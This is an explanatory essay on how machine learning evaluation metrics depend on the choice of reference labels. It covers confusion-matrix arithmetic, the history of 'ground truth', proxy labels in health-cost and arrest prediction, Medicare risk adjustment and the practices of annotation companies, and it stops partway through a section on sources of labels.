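# Whose perspective accuracy and validity measures encode in machine learning evaluation

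## What do accuracy, ground truth and validity mean in machine learning evaluation?

Evaluation in machine learning measures how well a model performs a task. Usually, the evaluator compares the model's outputs for a set of cases with answers that people have written down, called the "ground truth". Accuracy is the share of cases in which the two match. Because people choose what the answers record and who writes them, accuracy depends on those choices as well as on the model. Validity, a term from psychological testing, concerns whether a score supports the conclusions people draw from it.

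### Test sets and reference labels

A machine learning model learns its behavior from examples rather than hand-written rules. To build a spam filter, an engineer collects emails, asks people to label each one as spam or not spam, and trains the filter until its outputs match the labels. A filter could match them perfectly by storing every email in the collection, but it would be useless on new mail. So the engineer keeps part of the collection, called the held-out test set, out of training. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reduces the method to a simple rule: builders may do anything they like with the training data, then rank their models on the test set.

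Each test case pairs an input (the email) with a reference label (the mark). For $n$ cases with model outputs $\hat{y}_i$ and reference labels $y_i$,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i],$$

where the bracketed term is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Nothing in the formula refers to anything outside the dataset. Accuracy is agreement with the reference, and it coincides with truth only when the reference is right.

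A benchmark is a test set that a research community shares, along with an agreed way of scoring. One of the oldest in wide use is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, on which current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). The same work traces how benchmarks grew from a tool for funding decisions into the dominant way of evaluating models, so that researchers now justify a new algorithm largely by showing that it beats the previous best score. The MNIST figure is for low-resolution images. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) point out in *Position* that the dataset's makers shrank the images from 128 by 128 pixels to 28 by 28 because computers of the 1990s had so little memory. Thousands of digit classifiers since then accept only images of that size, so anyone with a modern scan has to shrink it first.

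### A worked confusion matrix

Suppose a model screens 1,000 scans for tumors. Suppose also, for the moment, that the reference labels are all correct, and that 100 of the scans really do show a tumor. The model flags 60 of those and misses 40. It also flags 30 scans that are clean. A confusion matrix sets this out by crossing the model's outputs with the reference labels:

| | Reference: tumor | Reference: no tumor | Total |
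|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 60 (true positives, TP) | 30 (false positives, FP) | 90 |
| Model does not flag | 40 (false negatives, FN) | 870 (true negatives, TN) | 910 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The standard metrics are different ways of dividing these cells by one another.

| Metric | Formula | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 930/1,000 = 93% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 60/90 = 67% |
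| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 60/100 = 60% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 30/900 = 3.3% |
| False negative rate | FN / (TP + FN) | 40/100 = 40% |

A program that never flags anything agrees with the reference on all 900 clean scans, so its accuracy is 90%, three points below the model's. Its recall is zero because it finds no tumors, and its precision is undefined because it makes no flags. Accuracy is misleadingly high for such a program whenever one class is much larger than the other, which is nearly always the case in screening.

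Geographers who check satellite maps call recall "producer's accuracy" and precision "user's accuracy", as Foody (2024) notes in *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment*. The producer of a forest map wants to know how much of the real forest the map shows, while someone using the map wants to know whether a patch marked as forest is forest. Precision depends heavily on how rare the condition is. If the same model, with the same recall and false positive rate, screened 1,000 people of whom only 10 had a tumor, it would detect 6 of the tumors and raise about 33 false alarms, for a precision of 15%.

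Researchers often want one number that copes better with unequal classes. The F1 score, 2TP / (2TP + FN + FP), combines precision and recall and comes to 0.63 here. The Matthews correlation coefficient uses all four cells,

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FN \times FP}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}},$$

and comes to 0.59.

All of these metrics need a yes or a no for each case. Many classifiers actually produce a score between 0 and 1, and flag whatever exceeds a threshold that somebody has set. A lower threshold catches more tumors at the price of more false alarms. The ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic") plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it, ROC AUC, equals the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half:

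$$\text{AUC} = P(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(S^+ = S^-).$$

If two scans with tumors score 0.9 and 0.4, and three without score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one scan with a tumor and one without. The scan with the tumor scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ordering gives an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

Calibration is a separate property. A model is calibrated if, among cases that receive the same score, the outcome occurs at the rate the score implies:

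$$P(Y = 1 \mid S = s) = s \quad \text{for every score } s.$$

If a model is calibrated, about 60 of 200 scans scoring 0.3 should show a tumor. Halving every score makes the model miscalibrated but doesn't change the AUC, because the order of the cases stays the same. In practice, the positives, the negatives and $Y$ all come from the reference labels, so an error in the labels affects both measures.

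### What a wrong reference does to the score

So far we have assumed that the labels are correct. Suppose instead that the annotators, the people who assign labels, mislabel one scan in twenty at random. They mark 95 of the 100 real tumors and 45 of the 900 clean scans as positive, which makes 140 reference positives. The model flags 57 of the 95 and, on average, 1.5 of the 45. Its measured recall is therefore 58.5/140, or 42%, and its measured accuracy drops from 93% to 88.7%, although the model has not changed.

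Labeling errors can also raise a model's score. Suppose the annotators overlook 20 of the 40 tumors that the model misses, and label everything else correctly. Those 20 scans now count as correct negatives, even though the patients have tumors. Recall rises to 60/80, or 75%, and accuracy rises to 95%.

Foody found both effects in simulations of a classifier that labels 85% of each class correctly. When the errors in the reference coincided with the classifier's own, all four metrics he examined came out too high. When the errors were independent, the metrics mostly came out too low, and for a very rare class a true recall of 85% could appear to be 15% even with a highly accurate reference. This happens because, when real positives are rare, nearly every case the reference labels positive is a mislabeled negative. The classifier correctly labels 85% of these cases negative, but each is counted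 as a miss. Reference errors also distort estimates of how common a class is. With a reference that is 86% accurate, a class that covers 1% of the land appears to cover 14.7%.

Imperfect reference data are also common. Foody cites a study of Amazonian land cover in which experts labeling the same places agreed 92.1% of the time on primary forest but only 48.8% on second-growth forest. Foody also cites a study whose researchers were satisfied with a reference dataset that was 82.4% accurate. Errors in the labels and in the model's output are likely to coincide when both draw on the same kind of evidence, for instance when experts check a satellite map against sharper satellite images without visiting the site.

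A researcher who knows the error rates of the reference labels can work out the true figures, and statistical methods can estimate those rates when they are unknown. But these corrections assume that each case has a true class and that its label is either right or wrong. That assumption seems safe for a patch of forest, but much less so for a joke that some readers find hateful and others find harmless. The history of the term "ground truth" helps explain why machine learning came to use it for both.

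### Where "ground truth" comes from

In *On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term*, Woodhouse (2021) uses the Oxford English Dictionary to trace the phrase "ground truth" to an 1833 poem, where it means a fundamental truth. In declassified CIA records, he found a January 1964 document that uses the term in its technical sense as if readers already knew it, and another from the following month with a footnote defining it as finding out the actual state of the terrain in support of airborne sensors. He could not establish who coined the technical term, but thinks it most likely came from military reconnaissance. The earliest civilian use he reports is from a conference on remote sensing, the study of the earth's surface from aircraft and satellites, whose proceedings were published in 1965.

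In remote sensing, "ground truth" literally meant measurements taken on the ground. A report from NASA's *Earth Resources Program Ground Truth Session* (1967) describes crews in Texas farmland who measured crops and soil while an aircraft passed overhead, keeping in touch by radio so that the two sets of readings would match in time. Hoffer's *The Importance of "Ground Truth" Data in Remote Sensing* (1971) reported that the term had already fallen out of favor, because the data sometimes contained collection errors and some of it came from aerial photographs rather than the ground. Hoffer preferred "surface observations". He also held that what to observe depends on the aim of the research. For example, a team using thermal sensors to look for plant disease might need to measure the humidity inside the canopy, but a team mapping crop species would not.

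The term "ground truth" reached machine learning through the computer classification of satellite images. In 1978 NASA published a manual by Joyce, *Procedures for Gathering Ground Truth Information for a Supervised Approach*, on sorting satellite images into types of land cover. "Supervised" has the same meaning there as in machine learning today, that the computer works from labeled examples, so the field observations served as training data. By then the term no longer always referred to observations on the ground. Tollmann (2024), in *Ground Truthing in Digital Technoculture*, notes a 1977 source in which an original image serves as the ground truth, and observes that "ground" has become a metaphor in machine learning, since nobody checks anything against the earth's surface. Woodhouse counted about 6,000 remote sensing articles that use the term, and more than 27,000 in other disciplines,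 most of them in computer science and engineering.

He wants his colleagues to stop using the term "ground truth". He argues that they are describing what measurement standards call an "accepted reference value", a figure that people have agreed to treat as true because the method behind it seems less uncertain than the one being tested. He makes a partial exception for crop mapping, where someone can visit the field and check what is growing there.

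Some machine learning datasets resemble the crop field, while others have nothing outside the dataset to check labels against, so researchers have come to use "ground truth" in different ways. Offenhuber (2025), in *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth*, found that some still mean the best available evidence about something outside the dataset. Others mean whatever labels were assigned, even if another AI model assigned them. Still others reject the idea of a single correct answer and treat disagreement between annotators as useful information. Högberg and colleagues go further and use "ground truth" as a countable noun, so that every dataset embodies one of several ground truths its makers could have constructed. This holds even for the crop field, where someone has to decide which crops get their own category. Some of the possible ground truths may still be better than others.

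### Constructs, proxies and validity

Much of what people want models to detect, such as toxicity, intelligence or a patient's need for care, cannot be observed directly. When an evaluation is meant to measure something like this, the thing is called a construct. Evaluators use a proxy label instead, which is a recorded quantity that stands in for the construct. For example, hospital records have no column for health need, but they do have one for what last year's treatment cost. A model can reproduce those costs almost perfectly and still rank patients badly by need. Its accuracy will look high because the evaluator computes it against the costs.

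Psychologists faced this problem long before machine learning researchers did, and they distinguish reliability from validity. Reliability is whether the same annotator, or a different one, would give the same label again. Validity is whether the score means what people take it to mean. A measure can be reliable without being valid. For example, two radiologists who trained together and both overlook the same kind of faint shadow will give matching but wrong labels to scans where it appears.

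Textbooks traditionally divide validity into kinds:

- Content validity is a matter of coverage. An arithmetic test made up entirely of additions lacks it.
- Criterion validity is agreement with some separately measured outcome, and if the outcome comes later the name is predictive validity. A university entrance test has it if high scorers go on to earn high grades.
- Construct validity, which the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out in 1955, is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the construct. A happiness questionnaire should give higher scores to contented people, and it is in trouble if it also gives them to depressed ones.

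Theorists still dispute whether the types of validity are separate properties or parts of a single one. Either way, an accuracy score amounts to criterion-related evidence, with the reference labels as the criterion, and it is only as informative as those labels.

### Four choices behind a score

Before anyone can fill in a confusion matrix, somebody has to choose what outcome the labels record, who assigns them, how to settle disagreements between labelers, and how much each kind of error counts.

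The choice of outcome determines what "positive" and "negative" mean, and it can change a score substantially. Högberg and colleagues describe a team that trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types and got 74% accuracy. The team then regrouped the same pixels into 5 broader types, trained again, and got 92%. Part of that gain is automatic, since confusing two terrains that now share a label no longer counts as an error. Whether 5 types are enough depends on what the people choosing a landing site need to tell apart. A popular mushroom dataset involves a similar decision. Its labels come from a field guide, and its makers prudently counted every species of unknown edibility as poisonous. The dataset doesn't record which species those were, so scores on it can't distinguish a model that has learned to recognize poisonous species from one that has learned to recognize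 species of unknown edibility.

The labelers and the rule for settling their disagreements determine which cases go in which column. If three radiologists read each scan and the majority decides, a scan they split on two to one gets the same label as one on which all three agreed. Some of the 100 tumors in the worked example could have been labeled by a split vote, and no one could tell which from the final labels alone.

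The evaluator weighs the errors last, when turning the four cells into one number. Accuracy combines the 40 missed tumors and 30 false alarms into 70 errors, so sending home a patient with an undetected tumor counts as much as calling a patient back for a second scan that finds nothing.

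## Whose goals decide the outcome a model is scored against?

Hospitals keep records to send bills, police forces to document arrests, and insurers to justify payments. People who build predictive models usually have to choose a target from records like these. Every metric in the previous section scores a model against whatever target was chosen, so a model can look accurate to the organization that kept the records and still be wrong for the people in them. The fullest evidence of this concerns a score that American hospitals used to allocate extra care.

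### A health score trained on cost

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programs, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Because places are expensive, the health systems use software to pick candidates. Developers normally keep such software secret, but for *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained one widely used product's scores for primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, along with the patients' bills, diagnoses and test results. Their main sample included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. A score above the 97th percentile automatically marked a patient for enrollment, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider enrollment.

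The product used a year of insurance claims data to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. The data included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. The product's stated purpose was to find people with complex health needs, so cost was a proxy label for those needs.

Black and White patients with the same score went on to have nearly the same costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But at equal scores, Black patients were sicker, with higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anemia. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

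Obermeyer and colleagues traced the gap to spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients. The difference was still $1,144 among patients with the same specific conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain it. The team lists other possible causes, such as transport, inflexible jobs, distrust of doctors and doctors' own biases, but its data don't separate them. Black patients were also billed for fewer specialist visits and planned operations and for more emergency visits and dialysis, which is roughly what one would expect if care arrives late.

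### Why one calibration rules out the other

Write $R$ for the score, $C$ for next year's cost and $H$ for the number of active chronic conditions, with $B$ and $W$ for Black and White patients. The two tests are then

$$\underbrace{E[C \mid R=r, B] = E[C \mid R=r, W]}_{\text{same score, same expected cost}} \qquad \underbrace{E[H \mid R=r, B] = E[H \mid R=r, W]}_{\text{same score, same expected illness}}$$

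Both tests are slightly weaker than calibration as defined earlier, because they require only that a given score correspond to the same average outcome in the two groups. The score roughly passed the first test and clearly failed the second.

A little algebra shows why. Suppose each additional condition adds $k$ dollars of spending in both groups, but the health system spends $d$ dollars less on a Black patient than on an equally sick White one:

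$$E[C \mid H=h, W] = a + kh, \qquad E[C \mid H=h, B] = a + kh - d.$$

Suppose also that the score carries no information about cost beyond illness and race. If we average over everyone with score $r$ and set the two expected costs equal, we get

$$E[H \mid R=r, B] - E[H \mid R=r, W] = \frac{d}{k}.$$

So unless $d$ is zero, a score that passes the cost test must fail the health test. With $d$ at $1,801 and an invented $k$ of $3,600, Black patients would need half a condition more than White patients to get the same score. This formula is simplified, since the real score also used past costs, and the measured gap at the 97th percentile was a full condition. If a score instead ranked equally sick patients equally, Black patients would have lower costs than White patients at every score level, and an auditor who checked only costs would conclude that the score overrates Black patients.

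Adding race as an input, the obvious repair, is therefore risky. In *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) retrained a cost model on a synthetic version of the hospital data that the original team released. When the model did not use race, White patients cost more than Black patients with the same score. Adding race corrected this error, as expected, but it also widened the gap in chronic conditions because the model could reproduce the lower spending on Black patients more accurately.

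Mhasawade and colleagues call a proxy such as health care cost biased if group membership still helps to predict it once the true outcome is known. Cost is biased in this sense if two equally sick patients of different races have different expected bills. To check this, a researcher needs at least one other measure that doesn't have the same problem. Mhasawade and colleagues assume that the number of chronic conditions is unbiased, and they leave open what to do when no such measure exists.

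### Changing the label

If the label causes the problem, changing it should help. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models in the same way on two-thirds of their data, again without race, and tested them on the rest. The first predicted total cost, the second avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third how many chronic conditions would flare up that year. The table shows how much of each outcome the 3% of patients with the highest scores accounted for, and what share of those patients were Black.

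| Label the model learned | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black share of top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The team describes the three models as performing similarly, which is nearly true for avoidable costs but somewhat overstated for the other outcomes. The illness model captures about a quarter less of total spending than the cost model, and the cost model captures about 30% less of the illness than the illness model. Still, the Black share of the top group nearly doubles from one label to another, which someone choosing between these models on predictive performance alone would have no reason to notice.

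In a simulation from the same study, the researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally sick at the margin. This raised the Black share of patients above the cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%. The larger figure needs some care because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses in the year the score was meant to predict. A real model has to predict those illnesses in advance, and the one trained on illness reached 26.7%.

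Doctors had the final say over many patients and could have corrected the score. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from picking patients at random among those with the same scores. The difference was not statistically significant in the team's own test. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the company then replaced the label with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health, and left the rest of the system unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

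### Arrest as a proxy for offending

Courts face a harder version of the problem. Before trial, a US judge often has to decide whether to detain someone, and may consult a score that estimates the risk to public safety. The developers of such scores train them on later arrests or convictions, because no database records who actually commits crimes. (The dispute over COMPAS, a score of this kind, was about how its errors fell on Black and White defendants, with rearrest as the usual reference.)

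Arrests depend on policing as well as on behavior. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, cite a Seattle study in which concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for White people doing the same. Another study they cite compared speeding tickets with speeds estimated from mobile phones and found that ticketing differed between neighborhoods even for the same amount of speeding.

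Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that adding an input to a model can worsen its predictions of the outcome people care about, even when it does little harm to predictions of the label in the training data. Engineers commonly assume that an extra input can't do much harm in either case, because a useless one will get little weight in training.

An invented example makes the mechanism visible. In two neighborhoods, people commit 4 offenses a year on average, with the same spread between individuals. Police make an arrest for half of the offenses in the first neighborhood and a quarter in the second. One person from each had a single arrest last year. If individual offending rates follow an exponential distribution and yearly counts follow a Poisson distribution, then the expected number of offenses next year, given one arrest and an arrest probability $p$, is

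$$\frac{2}{\tfrac{1}{4} + p}.$$

This comes to 2.7 for the first person and 4 for the second, because one arrest is weaker evidence of frequent offending where police catch more offenses. Multiplying by $p$ gives the expected number of arrests, 1.3 for the first person and 1 for the second. A model that ignores neighborhood scores the two equally, while one that includes it ranks the first person higher. That ranking is correct for arrests, but the second person has the higher expected number of offenses.

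The general rule needs four variables: the true outcome $Y$, the proxy $Y'$, the inputs $X$ already in the model and a candidate input $Z$. If $Z$ would enter the model linearly and change its predictions, leaving it out reduces the mean squared error on $Y$ whenever

$$\text{sign}\big(E[\text{Cov}(Y, Z \mid X)]\big) = -\,\text{sign}\big(E[\text{Cov}(Y', Z \mid X)]\big).$$

Among people who are alike on the other inputs, $Z$ goes up with the proxy and down with the truth, or the reverse. When the proxy differs from the truth only by random noise, the usual advice to use more information holds.

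A researcher can compute only one side of the condition from data. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues took 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county between 2013 and 2019 and trained two models to predict rearrest. One used age and number of past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. They then had to simulate the actual offending. When they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed districts offend less than others of the same age and record, the model without location had the higher AUC. When they assumed a strong enough relationship in the other direction, the model with location had the higher AUC. Researchers can't tell from the arrest data which assumption is right. An evaluator who reports how well either model predicts crime is therefore assuming something about how policing works, knowingly or not.

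In health care the team could run a better test, because the synthetic hospital data include illness as well as cost. They trained one model to predict cost from 150 inputs and another from 128, leaving out past spending and demographics. At every program size they tried, the smaller model was better at finding patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year. It also enrolled more Black patients. So a developer who has only the wrong label can sometimes limit the damage by leaving out inputs that mostly help to predict the label's error.

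### Outcomes that earlier decisions hide or change

Often an earlier decision determines whether a case has a label at all, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Suppose a judge releases 600 of 1,000 defendants and police rearrest 90 of them, or 15%. The other 400 stay in jail, so there is no record of whether they would have been rearrested if released. If 160 of them would have been, the rate for all 1,000 is 25%. A program that predicts "no rearrest" for everyone is then 85% accurate on the labeled cases but 75% accurate on the full group. Banks have the same problem with the loan applicants they reject, because they can't observe whether those applicants would have repaid.

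A decision can also change the outcome. A care program is supposed to prevent heart attacks, but it also sends patients to doctors, who add to their bills and notice health problems. In *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) used the hospital data to measure how often cost misrepresented medical need. The cost label had a false positive rate of 37% and a false negative rate of 39% among unenrolled patients, compared with 64% and 13% among enrolled patients. They attribute the difference to closer supervision, which raises bills. Selection may account for some of it, since the hospital chose patients partly because a model expected them to be expensive.

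Their method treats each person as having two possible outcomes, one under each decision, of which only one ever happens. For a decision $t$ and a patient with characteristics $x$, let $p^*_t(x)$ be the probability of the true outcome and $p_t(x)$ the probability that the records show it. Then

$$p_t(x) = (1 - \text{FNR}_t)\,p^*_t(x) + \text{FPR}_t\,\big(1 - p^*_t(x)\big),$$

where FNR and FPR are the error rates of the label, not of the model. If exactly half of each group truly had high needs, the records would show 49% of unenrolled patients and 75.5% of enrolled patients as high-cost. Solving the equation for $p^*_t$ recovers the truth, but it means dividing by $1 - \text{FPR}_t - \text{FNR}_t$, which is only 0.24 and 0.23 here. An error of one percentage point in the recorded rate becomes an error of about four in the corrected one.

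The correction also reweights the data to undo past selection, and it depends on several assumptions:

- No unrecorded factor influences both the decision and the outcome. This fails if doctors enroll patients who look frail in ways the chart doesn't mention.
- Every kind of patient had some chance of either decision.
- For a given decision, the label's error rates are the same for everyone. The hospital data appear to violate this, given that spending at equal illness differs by race, though one could estimate separate rates for each group.
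- Somebody knows the error rates, or knows enough to estimate them, for example that certain patients have no risk at all or how common the condition really is.

In simulations where Guerdan and colleagues supplied the true error rates, their corrected model got 73–75% accuracy, close to the 77% of a model trained on the true outcomes. With estimated rates, accuracy fell to 65–69%. A simpler model that accounted for the decision but ignored errors in the label got 75% when false positives and false negatives were equally common, slightly better than the full correction, but 51% when all the errors were false negatives.

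### Who gets a diagnosis

The hospital study measured health by chronic conditions, which are also labeled selectively, because a condition enters the records only once a doctor has diagnosed it. About 30% of people in England with type 2 diabetes or high blood pressure have no diagnosis, according to figures in *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026). If doctors test one group less often than another, a model trained on diagnoses will underestimate that group's risk, and the underestimate will look accurate on a test set drawn from the same records.

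Their proposed correction applies to diseases that get steadily worse. It assumes that each patient is in one of three stages (healthy, early disease or late disease), moves only forward, and reveals the current stage only when somebody runs a test. The stage at diagnosis helps to separate rare illness from rare testing: if doctors tend to find a group's disease late, they have probably been testing it too little. A hidden Markov model, a standard tool for inferring unseen stages from occasional observations, estimates the testing rates and each patient's likely history. The team then fills in new labels for undiagnosed patients, as though doctors had tested them as often as a reference group. If $A$ is a patient's actual group and $\tilde{A}$ is the group whose testing rate applies, with 0 for the reference group, the target is

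$$P\big(D^{\tilde{A}=0} = 1 \mid X, A\big),$$

the probability of a diagnosis $D$ under the reference group's testing rate. Real differences in risk between groups remain in the prediction.

The team applied this to chronic kidney disease in 123,460 participants of UK Biobank, a large research cohort. Diabetes raised the odds of a kidney test about tenfold. Women had lower odds than men (odds ratio 0.69), and non-White participants had higher odds than White ones, perhaps because of other illnesses that the model left out. The team estimated that only 58% of people with the disease had a diagnosis after five years. For people without diabetes, an ordinary model predicted too few cases, with a ratio of observed to expected cases of 1.55, where 1 is ideal. Leaving out sex, ethnicity and deprivation made no difference. The corrected model brought the ratio to 1.01.

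That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the "observed" cases include those the hidden Markov model filled in, so the corrected model agrees with labels from the method that trained it. Nobody tested the undiagnosed participants. The simulations are better evidence because the team set who truly had the disease. When all the assumptions held, the ratio for the undertested group improved from 1.34 to 1.01, but when the simulated tests missed some cases, it improved only from 1.33 to 1.20. The team also had to choose the reference group, and picked White men with diabetes, high blood pressure and cardiovascular disease who live outside the most deprived areas. The corrected label therefore means "would have a diagnosis if doctors watched everyone as they watch these men", which is closer to disease than the original label but still depends on how a health system diagnoses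 people.

### The case for cost

Obermeyer and colleagues themselves call cost a reasonable choice. Care management programs exist partly to save money, claims data record costs completely, and the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most common products by how well they predicted cost. The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect target, because the programs are for patients who would benefit from them, and health systems only assume that the sickest benefit most.

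For some purposes, cost is itself the construct to be measured. Medicare, the US public insurance program for people over 65 and some disabled people, pays private insurers in its Medicare Advantage branch a fixed amount per member. A linear regression on demographics and 115 diagnostic categories adjusts that amount for each person (Enache and Rose, 2026, *Time-to-Event Estimation with Unreliably Reported Events in Medicare Health Plan Payment*). If the payment for sick members fell short of what they cost, insurers would have reason to avoid them, so Medicare needs an accurate forecast of spending.

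*Risk Adjustment And Promoting Health Equity In Population-Based Payment* reports that Medicare's formula overpredicts yearly spending on Black and Hispanic beneficiaries by $376 to $1,264, even though their health is worse than the formula implies. The paper argues that this error is useful because it directs money toward people on whom the system now spends too little. Correcting it would make the formula more accurate about current spending but take that extra money away. According to the Becker's article *Medicare payment tool may disadvantage rural patients*, University of Pennsylvania researchers found in 2025 that the formula also overpredicts rural patients' spending and underpredicts their deaths.

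*A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* (2026) presents a model named Franklin that explains 48% of the variation in log cost among Black beneficiaries and 55% among Hispanic beneficiaries, compared with 14% and 9% for the current formula. Franklin places 15.8% of Black beneficiaries and 22.9% of Hispanic beneficiaries in the lowest tenth of predicted cost, close to the 16.0% and 23.1% whose actual costs were in the lowest tenth. The current formula places 10.1% and 12.2% there. If Medicare based payments on Franklin without any other change, insurers would probably receive less for many Black and Hispanic members, and the payment system would follow existing disparities more closely.

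One option is to keep predicting spending but specify what the totals should be. Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025), in *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms*, tested two methods that move payments for disadvantaged groups to a fairer target, one by constraining the regression and the other by adjusting its output. They report no sacrifice in predictive performance. A constrained regression can't fit its training data better than an unconstrained one, so this presumably means the loss was too small to matter. Their research paper, *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, notes that such methods avoid adding the groups as predictors, because doing so can reinforce inequities in the data, much as adding race did in the hospital example. Someone still has to decide what the fair target is, because spending records don't contain it.

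Sometimes a record comes close to what patients care about. In *Lowering the Cost of Healthcare*, Obermeyer (2025) told Congress that medical AI is fairly easy to regulate because it predicts measurable quantities, which an evaluator can check on new and representative data. His main example was a model that predicts sudden cardiac death from a heart tracing. Few people would dispute that choice of outcome. But the 2019 score would also have passed such a check if the regulator had checked it against cost.

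Financial incentives also distort diagnoses, which seem like the natural alternative to cost. Private Medicare plans earn more for each condition they report and keep the payment whatever care they provide, so they have an incentive to report too many. Enache and Rose cite estimates that this overreporting costs the government tens of billions of dollars a year. Researchers usually measure it by comparing private plans with traditional Medicare, where doctors are known to report too few conditions. To estimate how many those doctors leave out, Enache and Rose look for long-term conditions that appear in a patient's records one year and are missing the next.

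## How do institutions and experts produce the reference labels?

After a developer chooses an outcome, each case still needs a label. Billing departments and police forces have already recorded the labels for medical costs and arrests. For most images and texts, someone has to label each item, usually following someone else's instructions.

### From the client's email to the finished dataset

Outsourcing companies do much of the labeling for commercial AI. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, report several weeks of fieldwork at two of them in 2019. The one in Buenos Aires employed about 200 data workers, mainly young people from very poor neighborhoods, and paid annotators the legal minimum of $1.70 an hour. The one in Sofia used about 60 freelancers, nearly all refugees from the Middle East, and paid them by the picture. The team conducted 24 interviews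 in all, including some with managers at larger annotation companies and staff at a Berlin firm that buys labeled images.

In one of the Sofia projects, a local computer vision company wanted training data for facial recognition on phones and emailed a short list of instructions. Annotators were to draw a box around each face, mark it as male or female, assign it to one of a few age groups, and classify it as Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or "Afroamerican". The list had no Middle Eastern category, so most of the company's own workers would have been hard to classify. It also had no "can't tell" option.

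One of the three annotators, Ali, also briefed the others and checked their boxes, and the company's founder made the final quality check. Nobody brought Ali any questions. When the interviewer doubted that anyone could tell from a photo whether a person was over 65, Ali zoomed in on the skin around the eyes and said, "Everything is clear!" The founder said that if her team had doubts, they would ask the client and "usually obey everything that they say".

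In Buenos Aires, an annotator with a question asked a reviewer, who could pass it to a team leader, then to a quality analyst, and finally to the client. Colleagues seldom settled questions by discussing them. One reviewer recalled being sure of her interpretation on a project until the client rejected it, and she concluded that she "had been wrong all along". Managers at every company defined quality in roughly the same way, as doing what the client expects.

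The Buenos Aires team once got to write its own categories for vehicles filmed entering a gas station. The annotators began with five and soon had to decide whether an SUV is a car and whether an ambulance needs its own class. They found the freedom uncomfortable. The quality analyst said they tried "to guess what the client would value the most". To save time, each annotator counted a single category, which left nobody to check the count. The analyst expected the client to refuse to pay for cross-checking.

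The client receives the labels but usually no record of who settled the difficult cases or why. The annotators often know little about the client. Ali had also managed a project on photos of damaged cars without knowing what they were for. *Whose Truth?* (Miceli, 2022), a dissertation on annotation companies, describes their workers as kept apart from the rest of the production chain.

Miceli and colleagues did not measure how often a client's decision changed a label, and they chose companies with traditional hierarchies partly because authority would be easier to trace there. So their study is good evidence about who decides, but it doesn't show how different the datasets would have been if the annotators had decided. Clients have a fair claim to define some categories. A firm that sells damage estimates to insurers presumably knows which kinds of damage it needs to tell apart. The claim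 is weaker for the faces, because the people in the photos are affected by the list of categories and had no say in it.

### Four sources of labels

Clients are only one kind of authority. Högberg and colleagues regard any ground truth as one of several possible ones, and they divide the sources of labels into four kinds.

Even **direct measurement** involves choices. In a catalog of fresh impact craters on Mars, a crater counted as fresh only if one image showed the spot without it and a later image showed it there. A new crater with no earlier image of its location therefore did not count as fresh, however it looked. Merging the Mars terrain types, as described earlier, was a similar choice.

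**Expert interpretation** is a common source of labels in medicine. In one project, neurologists spent hours painting regions onto images of brain slices, and developers then treated those regions as the true values. Experts disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier readings. People who later use the labels also inherit decisions they can't see, such as the decision to label mushrooms of unknown edibility "poisonous".

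**Crowd consensus** labels come from many people with no special training, or from volunteers such as birdwatchers. Some kind of vote usually decides the final label, and the result hides any disagreement. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026), who reviewed annotation research published from 2020 to 2025, argue that the ground truth paradigm wrongly treats disagreement as technical noise.

Synthetic data gives the maker the most control. Researchers who insert artificial nodules into real lung scans know exactly where each one is, but they can't know from the labels whether real tumors look like the nodules they inserted.

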